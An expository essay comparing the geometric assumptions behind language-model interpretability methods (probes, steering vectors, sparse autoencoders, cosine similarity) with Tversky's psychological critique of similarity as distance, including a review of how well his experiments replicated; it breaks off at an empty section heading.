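# Geometric assumptions in language model interpretability and the psychological critique of similarity as distance

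## What probes, steering vectors and feature directions assume

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In between, it computes long lists of numbers that nobody designed and that people can't interpret just by looking at them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers encode and how the model uses them. Much of this work is geometric. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that stand for concepts such as sentiment or deception. They then measure how far points lie along those directions, move points along them, or compare the directions with each other.

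Psychologists had earlier used a similar geometric model to explain why people find some things more alike than others. They represented the things as points in a space and used distance to measure dissimilarity. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that this model fails for many human judgments, which can change with context and with the order of the comparison. Whether his objection applies to language models depends on what must be true for an interpretability method to work, which differs between methods.

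### Activations and directions

For each token, at each layer, the model computes one vector of numbers, called the token's activation or hidden state at that layer and usually written h. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of which appeared that year. They distinguish a strong version, on which every feature a model uses is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a given counterexample is not among the features it covers. A recent review, *Understanding AI from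 the Inside* (2026), calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) adds that researchers still do not agree on how to formulate it.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a toy case with two features, cat and happy. The examples here use the same features with simple numbers. Suppose activations have only two entries. Each unit of cat in a text adds (1, 0) to the activation, and each unit of happy adds (1, 1). A text with two units of cat and one of happy then has the activation h = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 1).

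### Reading, adding and decomposing

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. Training on labelled examples finds a weight vector w and a number b, and the probe's score for an activation h is w·h + b, where w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. A score above zero counts as "present". For cat, the right weights are (1, −1). Applied to this text's activation, (3, 1), they give 3 − 1 = 2, the true amount of cat. With b = −0.5, the score is above zero for any text with more than half a unit of cat. For happy, the weights (0, 1) give the correct amount, 1. An accurate cat probe cannot have weights that point along (1, 0), the direction that cat adds, because those weights would give 3 for this text by including its one unit of happy.

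Steering changes the activation while the model runs. The standard rule, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses as its basic setting, replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Researchers usually get v by subtraction. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) explains that Activation Addition takes the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and that later methods average this difference over many examples. In the toy model, two texts that differ by one unit of happy differ by (1, 1), so v = (1, 1). With α = 2, steering moves (3, 1) to (5, 3), which raises the happy probe's output from 1 to 3 and leaves the cat probe's output at 2.

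Adding two units of the happy probe's own weights, (0, 1), instead moves the activation to (3, 3). Happy rises to 3 as before, but cat falls to 0. Probes and steering vectors are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes how often researchers confuse them, by adding probe weights to activations or comparing probe weights with steering vectors by angle. Mathematically, a steering vector is a displacement within the space, while a probe is a function on it. Converting one into the other requires choosing one of many inner products, such as the dot product. An inner product is a rule that multiplies two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles.

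A sparse autoencoder does both jobs for many features at once, without labels. Its encoder gives each feature i a value fᵢ by computing a probe-like score and replacing any negative result with zero. Its decoder then approximates the activation h as a sum of fᵢ times a learned direction dᵢ, plus a constant vector. These directions form the dictionary, which has far more entries than the activation has dimensions, so many different sums can produce the same h. If the toy dictionary also held (0, 1), then (3, 1) could equally be 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1). Training chooses between such sums by penalizing the total size of the terms. That total is 2 + √2, about 3.4, for the original decomposition and 4 for the alternative, so training favors the original. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial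 model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance of the real ones.

### Four assumptions under one name

When researchers call a concept "linear", they may have any of four assumptions in mind:

- Reading: some linear function of the activation gives the value of the concept.
- Steering: adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept in what the model does.
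- Similarity: the angle or distance between two vectors measures how close their concepts are in meaning.
- Constancy: a direction keeps its meaning from one context to another.

A linear probe can read a feature from a model's activations even when no single vector can steer it. For example, when the days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a linear probe for Monday works. But the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector moves every day to the next. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the point more generally for image models, where linear separability is common but does not guarantee a consistent direction for manipulation.

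In their survey, Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. An accurate probe shows that an activation contains information about the input, but a researcher has to intervene and observe the output to find out whether later layers use that information. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) proves that measurement and intervention can share one vector per concept, given a suitable inner product. However, the proof concerns the last layer, and Lee and colleagues object that most probing and steering happens in the middle of the network.

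The assumption that researchers most easily make without noticing is constancy, the idea that a direction keeps the same meaning across contexts. Lee and colleagues hold that a claim of linear representation has no definite content until its author names the model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their cases is a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white stones were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. The "my stone" direction therefore stands for black on one move and white on the next. Earlier results with word vectors suggest similar caution. Vector arithmetic with a popular set of word vectors correctly answered 75% of one set of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", but less than 30% of a larger set. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language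 Models* (2026) notes that directions can also drift across layers and languages, and steering vectors do fail on some inputs.

The methods draw on these assumptions in different combinations:

| Practice | Reading | Steering | Similarity | Constancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | No | No | Yes, on texts unlike its training examples |
| Steering vector | No | Yes | No | Yes, if one vector serves every prompt |
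| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, in the encoder | Only when researchers steer with its features | No | Yes, one dictionary serves all texts |
| Comparing concept vectors by cosine | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the result is to describe the concepts in general |

### Distances and cosines

A distance, in the mathematical sense, is any function δ that gives each pair of points a non-negative number and obeys three rules. Tversky stated them as the axioms he meant to test against human judgment:

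- Minimality: δ(a, b) ≥ δ(a, a) = 0. Nothing is closer to a thing than the thing itself, and everything is at distance zero from itself.
- Symmetry: δ(a, b) = δ(b, a).
- The triangle inequality: δ(a, b) + δ(b, c) ≥ δ(a, c). A detour is never shorter than the direct route.

A probe takes one activation and returns a number about it. Steering adds a vector to an activation and is judged by how the output changes. Neither method assumes a distance function between pairs of objects, so symmetry and the triangle inequality do not apply.

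Suppose we replace every activation (x, y) in the toy model with (x − y, y). The text at (3, 1) moves to (2, 1). Cat's direction stays at (1, 0), and happy's moves from (1, 1) to (0, 1). If we change the probes to match, to (1, 0) and (0, 1), they still return 2 for cat and 1 for happy, and adding happy's direction still raises only happy. But the angle between the two directions changes from 45 to 90 degrees. Yao and colleagues conclude more generally that none of the usual forms of the hypothesis needs an inner product, but the cosines that people offer as evidence for it do. Training does not determine which inner product to use, so choosing one is a separate problem.

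In practice, these methods do use vector lengths. Many recipes for training a probe penalize long weight vectors, the effect of a steering strength α depends on the length of v, and training a sparse autoencoder minimizes the squared length of its reconstruction error. These lengths matter for fitting and calibration, but using them does not require assuming that nearby vectors mean similar things.

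The similarity assumption usually relies on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) illustrates this with hand-picked vectors for three phrases, placing "cancer therapy" at (1, 0), "tumor treatment" at (0.8, 0.6) and "weather forecast" at (0, 1). The cosine of "cancer therapy" with "tumor treatment" is 0.8, and with "weather forecast" it is 0. Multiplying any of the vectors by five leaves the cosines unchanged because only direction counts. Swapping the two vectors also changes nothing, because the dot product multiplies matching entries, and 0.8 times 1 equals 1 times 0.8. Cosine similarity is therefore symmetric for any two vectors, however the model is trained.

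Cosine similarity is still not a distance, because it is largest for identical directions, where a distance would be zero. One minus the cosine fixes this, and many people call it "cosine distance", but Schubert (2021) points out in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* that it breaks the triangle inequality. For example, it is 0.2 between "cancer therapy" and "tumor treatment" and 0.4 between "tumor treatment" and "weather forecast", but 1 between "cancer therapy" and "weather forecast", which is more than the 0.6 total of the other two.

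This does not exempt cosine from Tversky's critique, because the angle satisfies the triangle inequality, and so does the straight-line distance between the two vectors once both have length one. Both rank pairs in the same order as the cosine, so anyone who reads meaning from cosines has accepted the substance of the distance picture, even if they don't call the cosine a distance. Schubert also derives the limit that the triangle inequality puts on cosines. If a and b have a cosine of 0.8, and so do b and c, then the cosine of a and c cannot be below 0.28.

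### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg and colleagues give the main result against the claim that the similarity assumption follows from the others, which is the claim that concepts a model stores and reads linearly must end up at meaningful angles. They split the hypothesis into two parts. Linear representation describes how features combine into an activation h. It requires that h = Az, where z lists the values of all the features and each column of the matrix A is one feature's representation vector. In the toy model these vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Linear accessibility describes how features can be read from h. It requires that each feature have a probe vector whose dot product with h returns the feature's value to within a small error.

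Garg and colleagues then asked how many neurons (entries in the activation) a layer needs to hold m features when at most k of them are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, older results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues proved that on the order of k² log m neurons are enough and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. With a million features, ten active at a time, and constants ignored, k log(m/k) is about 115 and k² log m is about 1,400. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the first figure and quadruples the second. Adding a threshold and a simple non-linearity to the probe does not substantially lower the requirement.

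Active features interfere with one another's probes. The score of a probe for cat includes a contribution from every other active feature, equal to that feature's value times the dot product of its representation vector with the cat probe. With k features active, each of these dot products has to be smaller than about 1/k of the tolerable error. Random vectors in d dimensions typically have dot products of around 1/√d, so d has to grow with the square of k. Even so, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a model could plausibly store far more concepts than it has dimensions.

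The condition requires each feature's representation vector to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probe vectors. It doesn't restrict the angle between two representation vectors, which matters for the similarity assumption. Garg and colleagues use this in a construction that starts from a large set of nearly perpendicular vectors, one per feature, each serving as both the feature's representation vector and its probe vector. They then add the same large vector to every representation vector, and a second large vector, perpendicular to the first, to every probe vector. The representation vectors now point in almost the same direction as one another, with cosines close to 1, and the same is true of the probe vectors, yet every probe still works. In the toy model, which has a milder version of the same oddity, the cosine between cat and happy is +0.71 for their representation vectors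 and −0.71 for their probe vectors.

These odd arrangements need long vectors. Garg and colleagues show that if every representation and probe vector has length close to 1, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide and different features must be nearly perpendicular. Angles therefore carry information under extra conditions, which researchers have to check in a real model.

Measurements in real models give the cosine some support. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports on 1,036 concept vectors used for both probing and steering. The vector for warmth versus coldness had a median cosine of 0.163 with the others, and semantically related concepts aligned much more strongly. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), the cosine between two semantic axes predicted how strongly the matching scales correlated in a survey of people. Steering along one axis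 also shifted the model's ratings on another in proportion to the cosine between them. The steering result is more informative for interpretability because it ties the angle to the model's behavior. The survey result ties the angle to people's responses, but it does little to address Tversky's argument, because correlations are symmetric by construction and so cannot show whether people's judgments of similarity are the same in both directions.

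### From human judgments to a model's vectors

Tversky studied how people judge the similarity of things such as countries or drawings. Applying his findings to the inside of a language model requires a further premise. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind that helps to identify this premise. The vehicle of a representation is the internal item that does the representing, here a vector or a direction, and its content is what it represents, such as cats. Asymmetric judgments are facts about how people compare contents. They do not imply that the vehicles stand in asymmetric relations, and a symmetric cosine between two vehicles does not prevent a model from giving asymmetric answers when asked to compare the contents.

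The premise could take either of two forms. The first is that the vectors should match human judgment, which a researcher assumes when taking a high cosine to mean that people would find two concepts alike. Tversky's findings then count directly against the cosine wherever human judgments are asymmetric or depend on context. The second is that the model's own comparisons behave like distances, so a geometric description of them is correct whatever people judge. The architecture gives some reason to doubt this. In attention, the operation by which one token draws information from others, the model multiplies a query vector computed from one token with a key vector computed from the other, using different weights for each. Swapping the tokens generally changes the score. Yao and colleagues add that angles among the keys alone, or among the queries alone, can change while the model computes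 exactly the same function.

A deception probe that computes w·h + b needs neither premise, and the critique of similarity as distance gives no reason to distrust it, though it may still fail for lack of constancy. A map of concepts based on cosine similarities does need at least one of the premises. The remaining question is whether either premise holds, and for which uses of a model's vectors.

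## The human experiments against similarity as distance

Anyone who takes a high cosine to mean that people would find two concepts alike is assuming that people's sense of similarity behaves like a distance. For decades, most psychologists who studied similarity assumed the same. They asked people to rate how alike things were, or counted how often people mistook one thing for another, and then used a computer to arrange the things as points whose distances fitted the data. Amos Tversky, a psychologist at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, tested whether his students' similarity judgments followed the rules of a distance. Some of his results have held up much better than others, and the best-known ones are not the most reliable.

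### Objections to the three axioms

Minimality implies that all objects are equally similar to themselves. Tversky pointed out that when people see two identical stimuli and judge whether they are the same, how often they answer correctly depends on the stimulus. In some recognition experiments, people identify an object as some other object more often than as itself. These results count against minimality only if the rates of such answers measure similarity, and Tversky called the axiom only "somewhat problematic".

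Tversky mainly challenged the assumption that similarity is symmetric. A statement of the form "a is like b" has a subject, a, and a referent, b, and swapping them can change its meaning. "A man is like a tree" suggests that the man has roots, while "a tree is like a man" suggests that the tree has a life history. People say that an ellipse is like a circle, or that a portrait resembles the person, but rarely the reverse. Tversky proposed that people choose the more salient object as the referent, and that they judge the less salient object to be more similar to the more salient one than vice versa.

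Tversky adapted an example from William James to argue against the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The example is hard to turn into a refutation because a rating scale has no natural zero. Suppose that ratings put Jamaica 2 units from Cuba, Cuba 3 units from Russia, and Jamaica 9 units from Russia. The route through Cuba is 5 units, shorter than the direct route, which violates the inequality. But a defender may add 4 to every distance between different countries. The distances become 6, 7 and 13, and the inequality holds. Tversky concluded only that theories of similarity should not rest on the triangle inequality.

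This defense is harder to make for cosines, because their scale is fixed. If Jamaica and Russia each had a high cosine with Cuba, Schubert's bound implies that their cosine with each other could not be close to zero.

### The contrast model

In place of points, Tversky represented each object as a set of features. If A is the set of features of object a, and B the set for object b, then A∩B contains the features they share, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. His contrast model gives the similarity of a to b as

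S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

The function f measures the salience of a set of features, meaning how prominent they are to the person judging. The weights θ, α and β are zero or greater, so shared features raise similarity and distinctive features lower it. If the features are the strokes of block letters, E is more similar to F than to I because E and F share more strokes. Tversky derived the formula from assumptions about how people order pairs by similarity. The main assumption is that the ordering produced by any two of the three terms does not depend on the value of the third.

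Asymmetry comes from the weights. Tversky assumed that people attend more to the subject of a comparison than to the referent, so that α is larger than β. Take North Korea and China, and suppose that their common features have a total salience of 4, North Korea's distinctive features 2 and China's 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2:

- North Korea's similarity to China is 4 − 0.5×2 − 0.2×6 = 1.8.
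- China's similarity to North Korea is 4 − 0.5×6 − 0.2×2 = 0.6.

China has more distinctive features, and they lower the similarity score more when China is the subject. The two orders give the same score if the two countries' distinctive features are equally salient, or if α equals β. Tversky expected equal weights when people are asked how similar two things are to each other. With both weights at 0.35, the score in the example is 1.2 in either order.

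The model drops minimality too. An object compared with itself has only shared features, so in this example North Korea's similarity to itself is 6 and China's is 10. The model still includes one kind of distance as a special case. If θ is 0, both other weights are 1, and the saliences of separate features add up, then the model's dissimilarity is the total salience of the features that only one of the two objects has, and this total obeys all three axioms.

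To test the model on ordinary ratings, Tversky had 48 students rate the similarity of all 66 pairs of 12 vehicles, such as bus, raft and sled, while 40 others listed the features of each vehicle. Counts of shared and distinctive features together correlated 0.72 with the ratings. Weighting each feature by how many people listed it raised the correlation to 0.87. This supports feature matching, but the students rated how similar two vehicles were to each other, rather than how similar one was to the other, so the result doesn't show whether a distance would have done worse.

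The weights of shared and distinctive features vary with the material. Ritov, Gati and Tversky (1990), in *Differential Weighting of Common and Distinctive Components*, estimated them by adding a component to one or both members of a pair and measuring the change in similarity ratings on a 20-point scale. When two descriptions of people gained the same trait, such as being a naturalist, their similarity rose by 6.5 points on average, and when only one gained it, similarity fell by 0.3. The pattern was reversed for pictures, where adding a detail such as a cloud to both raised similarity by 1.1 points and adding it to only one lowered similarity by 2.7. Scrambling the parts of a picture shifted the weights toward shared features. The contrast model can fit all of these results by changing its weights, which makes it hard to refute.

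The result for descriptions counts more against straight-line distance than against cosine similarity. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a trait adds the same vector to every activation that contains it. Adding that vector to two activations leaves the straight-line distance between them unchanged, because it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, whereas people's similarity ratings rose by a third of the scale. Adding a shared vector can raise the cosine, however. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0, and adding (0, 0, 1) to both raises it to 0.5.

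### Asymmetry in ratings and in errors

Tversky's best-known test used 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other, such as the United States and Mexico. One group of 69 students confirmed which country was more prominent. Another 69 chose between two phrasings for each pair, and in all 21 cases most chose the one with the less prominent country as the subject. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three preferred the reverse. Then two groups of 77 rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 20, with the countries in opposite orders. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country was the subject (t(20) = 2.92, p < .01). Researchers have since repeated the study with language models.

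The following year, Tversky and Gati published the averages for every pair in *Studies of Similarity*. The asymmetry was small, at 0.42 points on the 20-point scale. The students rated China's similarity to North Korea at 13.1 and North Korea's similarity to China at about 14.2, but the difference was reversed for Japan and the Philippines. The averages varied much more between pairs, from 3.4 for the Soviet Union and Israel to about 17 for the United States and Canada. A map with one symmetric distance per pair could therefore fit most of the variation.

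Other ratings agreed with the prediction. When students rated difference instead of similarity, they rated the prominent country as more different from the less prominent one than the reverse, by 0.63 points. Similarity ratings for 16 pairs of geometric figures showed an asymmetry of 0.56 points, with the better-formed or more complex figure counted as the salient one.

Errors are harder to attribute to the wording of a question. Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed pairs of block letters on a noisy screen for about a millisecond each, and 32 people pressed a key to say whether the two were identical. One letter in each pair was the standard, which the viewer knew in advance. In 19 pairs, one letter contained the other, as E contains F. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the fuller letter was the standard and 12.4% of the time when the contained letter was. Nobody had to name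 a letter, so this difference does not fit the way psychologists had usually explained lopsided confusions, as a bias toward certain responses such as naming common letters.

Tversky also reanalyzed older data on Morse code, in which 598 people had heard pairs of signals and said whether they were the same. Among 555 comparisons between signals of different length, "same" answers were more frequent with the shorter signal first in 336 cases and with the longer first in 181. In a later experiment by another researcher, which used patterns of tones, the corresponding counts were 241 and 117. These data show that order matters. They are weaker evidence for Tversky's explanation, because nothing in the task made one signal the subject of the comparison. He used the direction of the asymmetry to infer that the first signal was the subject, but the asymmetry was what he wanted to explain.

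Eleanor Rosch had found a similar asymmetry with prototypes, the examples people treat as the reference points of a category. Her participants preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". When she fixed one item of a pair at the center of a board and asked people to place the other at a distance that felt right, they placed it closer if the fixed item was the prototype.

Despite these findings, Tversky wrote that symmetry holds in many contexts and "serves as a useful approximation in many others". Tversky and Gati called their effects relatively small and compared the geometric model to the plane geometry that surveyors use on a round earth. Plane geometry works well over short distances, but its success is not evidence that the earth is flat. Carol Krumhansl and Robert Nosofsky later defended geometric models by adding terms that produce asymmetries.

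Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, set out to extend the asymmetry in similarity ratings but could not reproduce it. In their first experiment, 84 students rated the similarity of pairs of countries and pairs of animals from 1 to 9. When the list contained only these pairs, the animals averaged 4.88 in both directions. The countries averaged 5.48 with the prominent one as referent and 5.39 with it as subject, a difference well within chance. Five of the pairs came from Tversky's own list. Naming a dimension, as in "with respect to size", did not produce the asymmetry either.

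Their second experiment used 30 pairs from many domains, such as zebra and skunk, and 261 students. Similarity ratings for the two directions differed by 0.02 points in one condition and 0.06 in another, both times against Tversky's prediction. Part of the problem was that Tversky's two measures of prominence, asking people directly and asking which phrasing they preferred, barely correlated for these pairs, though they had agreed almost perfectly for countries. Direction did affect which features people thought of. They listed more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent in 23 of 29 pairs, as the contrast model would suggest, but the ratings did not reflect this difference.

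An asymmetry appeared only in the third experiment. Aguilar and Medin kept the 12 pairs with the clearest difference in prominence and had each person rate each pair in both directions, one immediately after the other. The average rating was 4.22 with the prominent item as referent and 3.97 with it as subject. Presenting the two orders together draws attention to the direction, so people may have concluded they were supposed to answer differently. Aguilar and Medin also repeated a 1996 experiment by Catrambone and colleagues that had found a small asymmetry between familiar and unfamiliar countries. The difference was less than a tenth of a point and was not reliable, even in a pooled sample twice the size of the original.

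The failures do not show that Tversky's result was a fluke. His 0.42-point difference on a 20-point scale corresponds to about 0.18 on a 9-point scale, and the first experiment had roughly 21 people per condition compared with his 77, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size. Even in his data, the asymmetry held in only 15 of the 21 pairs. An effect this small and this sensitive to procedure is a weak reason to reject the cosine as a rough guide to human ratings.

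### Context effects and the problem of substitution

Tversky's other main claim was that similarity depends on which objects are under consideration. He called a feature diagnostic if it is useful for sorting them. Being real doesn't help sort a set of actual animals, but it does help when the set also includes a centaur and a mermaid. He predicted that as a feature becomes more diagnostic, it becomes more salient, and objects that share it then look more alike.

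In his main example, students chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Two of the options were always Sweden and Hungary, and the third was either Poland or Norway. Poland invites people to sort the countries by political system, which puts Austria with Sweden. Norway invites a sorting by geography, which puts Austria with Hungary. The choices followed:

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
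|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

In a similar experiment with drawings of faces, students chose the face most similar to a neutral one. The frowning face got 44% of the choices when the other two options were smiling, and 12% when one of them was a second frowning face.

The Austria set is not typical. Across all 20 sets of countries, with 35 students in each group, the average shift was 9 percentage points. Tversky and Gati also asked groups of 33 students to rank the options in the same sets. The average shift in first-place rankings was 11 points, but Sweden's share in the Austria set moved by only 3 points, a difference of one student.

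Tversky's account also predicts an extension effect, in which features shared by all the objects in a set begin to affect judged similarity once the set includes objects that lack them. Students rated the similarity of neighboring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland, in lists of only European pairs, only American pairs, or both. Average similarity was 0.57 points higher on the 20-point scale in the mixed lists (p < .05). In the published averages, nearly all of this increase came from the American pairs, which rose by about one point. The European pairs rose by an average of 0.14 points, and half of them fell. Tversky's account does not explain this difference.

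Asking about difference instead of similarity can also change how people rank pairs. If similarity and difference are opposites, as a distance implies, the pair that people choose as more similar should not also be the pair they choose as more different. Tversky and Gati showed students 20 sets of two pairs of countries. They asked one group of 30 which pair in each set was more similar, and another group of 30 which was more different. In one set, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as more similar, and 70% chose them as more different. Across the 20 sets, the two percentages for the better-known pair added up to 113.5 on average, but they would add up to 100 if the judgments were exact opposites. The sum was above 100 in 14 sets and below it in five.

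The contrast model explains this by giving shared features more weight when people judge similarity and distinctive features more weight when they judge difference. Students knew a lot about the two Germanys, so that pair had many features of both kinds. Aguilar and Medin later found the expected change in attention. Shared features made up 32% of the features people listed while judging similarity and 19% of those they listed while judging difference. The exception is limited to carefully chosen cases. When students rated 21 pairs of countries for both similarity and difference, the two ratings had a correlation of −0.98.

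The diagnosticity experiments have a flaw that Medin, Goldstone and Markman identified in 1995. A change in what people choose does not require any change in how similar things seem to them. Their alternative is substitution, which economists know from shopping. If a shop that sells vanilla ice cream starts to sell chocolate, some vanilla buyers switch, though they like vanilla as much as before. Applied to the faces, it works as follows:

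1. Suppose that half of all people find the neutral face closer to a frown, and the other half find it closer to a smile. Nothing changes their minds.
2. With one frowning and two smiling options, the first half all choose the frowning face, which gets 50%. The second half divide between the two smiling faces, which get 25% each.
3. With two frowning options and one smiling, the first half divide and the second half do not. The original frowning face drops to 25%, and the original smiling face rises from 25% to 50%.

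This is the pattern Tversky predicted, even though no one's view of similarity has changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by having people rank all the options and counting how many place the original frowning face above the original smiling one. Substitution leaves that share at 50% in both sets, while a real diagnosticity effect would change it.

Tversky's percentages allow a rough check of how much of the shift substitution could explain. The assumption least favorable to him is that everyone who chose Norway would have ranked Sweden above Hungary, and everyone who chose Poland would have ranked Hungary above Sweden. On that assumption, 49% preferred Sweden to Hungary in the first set and 40% (14 + 26) did in the second, so the shift shrinks from 35 points to 9, or about three students out of 35. In the experiment with faces, the same assumption reduces the shift only from 32 points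 to 24. Tversky reported that a version with rankings gave the same results, but he counted only first places, so substitution could still have produced them.

Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the test with preregistered plans and larger samples, and had people first choose and then rank. They replaced countries that no longer existed and checked with separate groups whether the third option still changed how people sorted each set, which it did in nearly every case. The table gives the change in percentage points, with positive numbers in the direction Tversky predicted. For the faces, the two figures for choices refer to the frowning and the smiling face.

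| Experiment | People judging similarity | Change in choices | Change in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Dutch students | 254 | −6.3 and +0.8 | −2.9 |
| Faces, US online workers | 202 | +13.8 and +22.7 | +17.5 |
| Countries, Dutch students | 198 | +7.8 on average | −1.2 |
| Countries, US online workers | 201 | +4.4 on average | +1.2 |

Evers and Lakens estimated the average effect on choices at 4.75 points, so the original pattern replicated at about half its former size. The pooled effect on rankings was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.25, which is consistent with either no effect or a small one. The American result for faces stands out, and Evers and Lakens could not say whether it was a false positive. They suggested that the diagnosticity effect may occur for features people can see but not for facts they know about countries.

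Few earlier studies had tested the diagnosticity effect, and their results were mixed. Evers and Lakens reanalyzed data from a study with Chinese and Australian participants and found no significant effect. Two of Lakens's own classroom samples showed no significant effect either. However, in unpublished work using rankings of geometric shapes, Medin and Kroll found that the option favored by diagnosticity won 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

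In *Context effects in similarity judgments* (2022), Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues proposed that the results were inconsistent because a second effect, attraction, works in the opposite direction. Their 210 online participants saw a target spiral and chose the most similar of three others. Two of the options were equally far from the target in size, one larger and one smaller, and the third varied. When the third spiral was close in size to one of the two, participants chose that neighbor less often, as in Tversky's experiments. When the third was clearly a worse match to the target than its neighbor, they chose the neighbor more often than the option on the other side. A second experiment with vertical lines found the same reversal when the third line was longer than the target. The pattern did not appear when the third line was shorter, but the researchers' check on the spacing of the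 lines had also failed in that case.

Substitution cannot explain attraction, because an extra option that only draws choices away from its neighbor can never make that neighbor more popular. Context must therefore affect choices in some other way too. But Yearsley and colleagues recorded choices, not rankings, so substitution could still explain the half of their result that resembles Tversky's.

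### Similarity in what respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a more radical objection in 1972, when he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Any two things share indefinitely many properties and differ in indefinitely many others, so calling them similar is uninformative until one adds in what respect. If Mary says that John is like Bill, her listener learns little until she explains that both are keen chess players, and once she has explained this, the word "similar" adds nothing. The Jamaica example illustrates the point, because the respect changes from geography to politics halfway through.

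Tversky and Gati answered that similarity does vary, but in a lawful way that a theory can describe. In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Medin, Goldstone and Gentner took the objection further and asked what determines the respects in which things are compared when nobody states them. They argued that the act of comparison largely does. In one experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. One drawing could be seen as having either three prongs or four. Students tended to say it had three when it was paired with a clearly three-pronged object, and four when it was paired with a four-pronged one. For such ambiguous drawings, descriptions that fitted the other drawing in the pair outnumbered those that did not by about three to one.

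They also found a context effect in ratings, where there are no votes to divide. Students rated the similarity of pairs of words from 1 to 9, either alone or next to another pair. Black and white scored 2.2 alone and 4.0 when the students were also comparing black with red. People notice only how black and white differ when they see the pair alone, but adding red makes it relevant that both are colors without hue. Across eight such sets, the average rating rose from 4.5 to 5.5 for opposites and from 5.0 to 5.3 for the other pairs. In two of the sets, the order reversed. For example, students rated sunrise as more similar to sunbeam than to sunset when they rated the pairs separately, but more similar to sunset when they saw all three words.

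Medin and colleagues did not accept that the respects in which things are compared fully explain a judgment of similarity. Such a judgment usually combines many properties, and how people combine them also needs explaining. The judgment is also useful because it is open-ended. If two snakes are alike in many ways, a person who knows that one is venomous has reason to be careful with the other.

This objection divides the interpretability methods much as the axioms do. The cosine between two activations measures their similarity without specifying in what respect they are similar. It weighs every direction in the space according to how the model uses it, and nobody has checked that a person making the comparison would weigh them that way. A probe for factuality compares texts in one respect, chosen in advance, and two texts with similar scores are similar only in that respect.

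### How firmly the findings stand

The best-supported result is that shared and distinctive features carry different weights in different kinds of comparison. The effects are large. Gati and Tversky found the contrast between words and pictures with more than 50 components, and Ritov and colleagues later reproduced it. However, both studies come from the same small circle of researchers, which weakens the evidence.

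Asymmetry in errors is the next best-supported finding. It appears in three data sets, two of which other researchers had collected for other purposes. Tversky's explanation of its direction is less certain than the asymmetry itself. Two other findings have less support because each rests on a single study, though the results were clear. In one, people chose the same pairs as both more similar and more different. In the other, Medin and colleagues shifted people's ratings by adding a third word.

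The asymmetry in ratings is less secure than either. It may well be real, but it amounts to about 2% of the scale, and careful attempts to reproduce it mostly failed. The extension effect is even less secure, since it depends on one study, only just reached significance and hardly appeared in half of the material. The Jamaica example is not an experiment.

The diagnosticity effect with countries is the weakest of the experimental findings, because substitution can explain the part that replicates. The question is open for faces. The ratings of black and white are better evidence that context changes similarity than the often-cited example of Austria, Sweden and Hungary.

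## Vector models that allow asymmetry and context effects

Even if all the effects Tversky reported are real, including those with weaker evidence, they refute only one model of similarity. That model represents each object as a fixed point and treats the similarity of two objects as a fixed decreasing function of the distance between their points. Distance is the same in both directions and depends only on the two points, so neither the order of comparison nor a third object can change the similarity. Many other models also use vectors, and some of them easily produce these effects.

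### Adding density to distance

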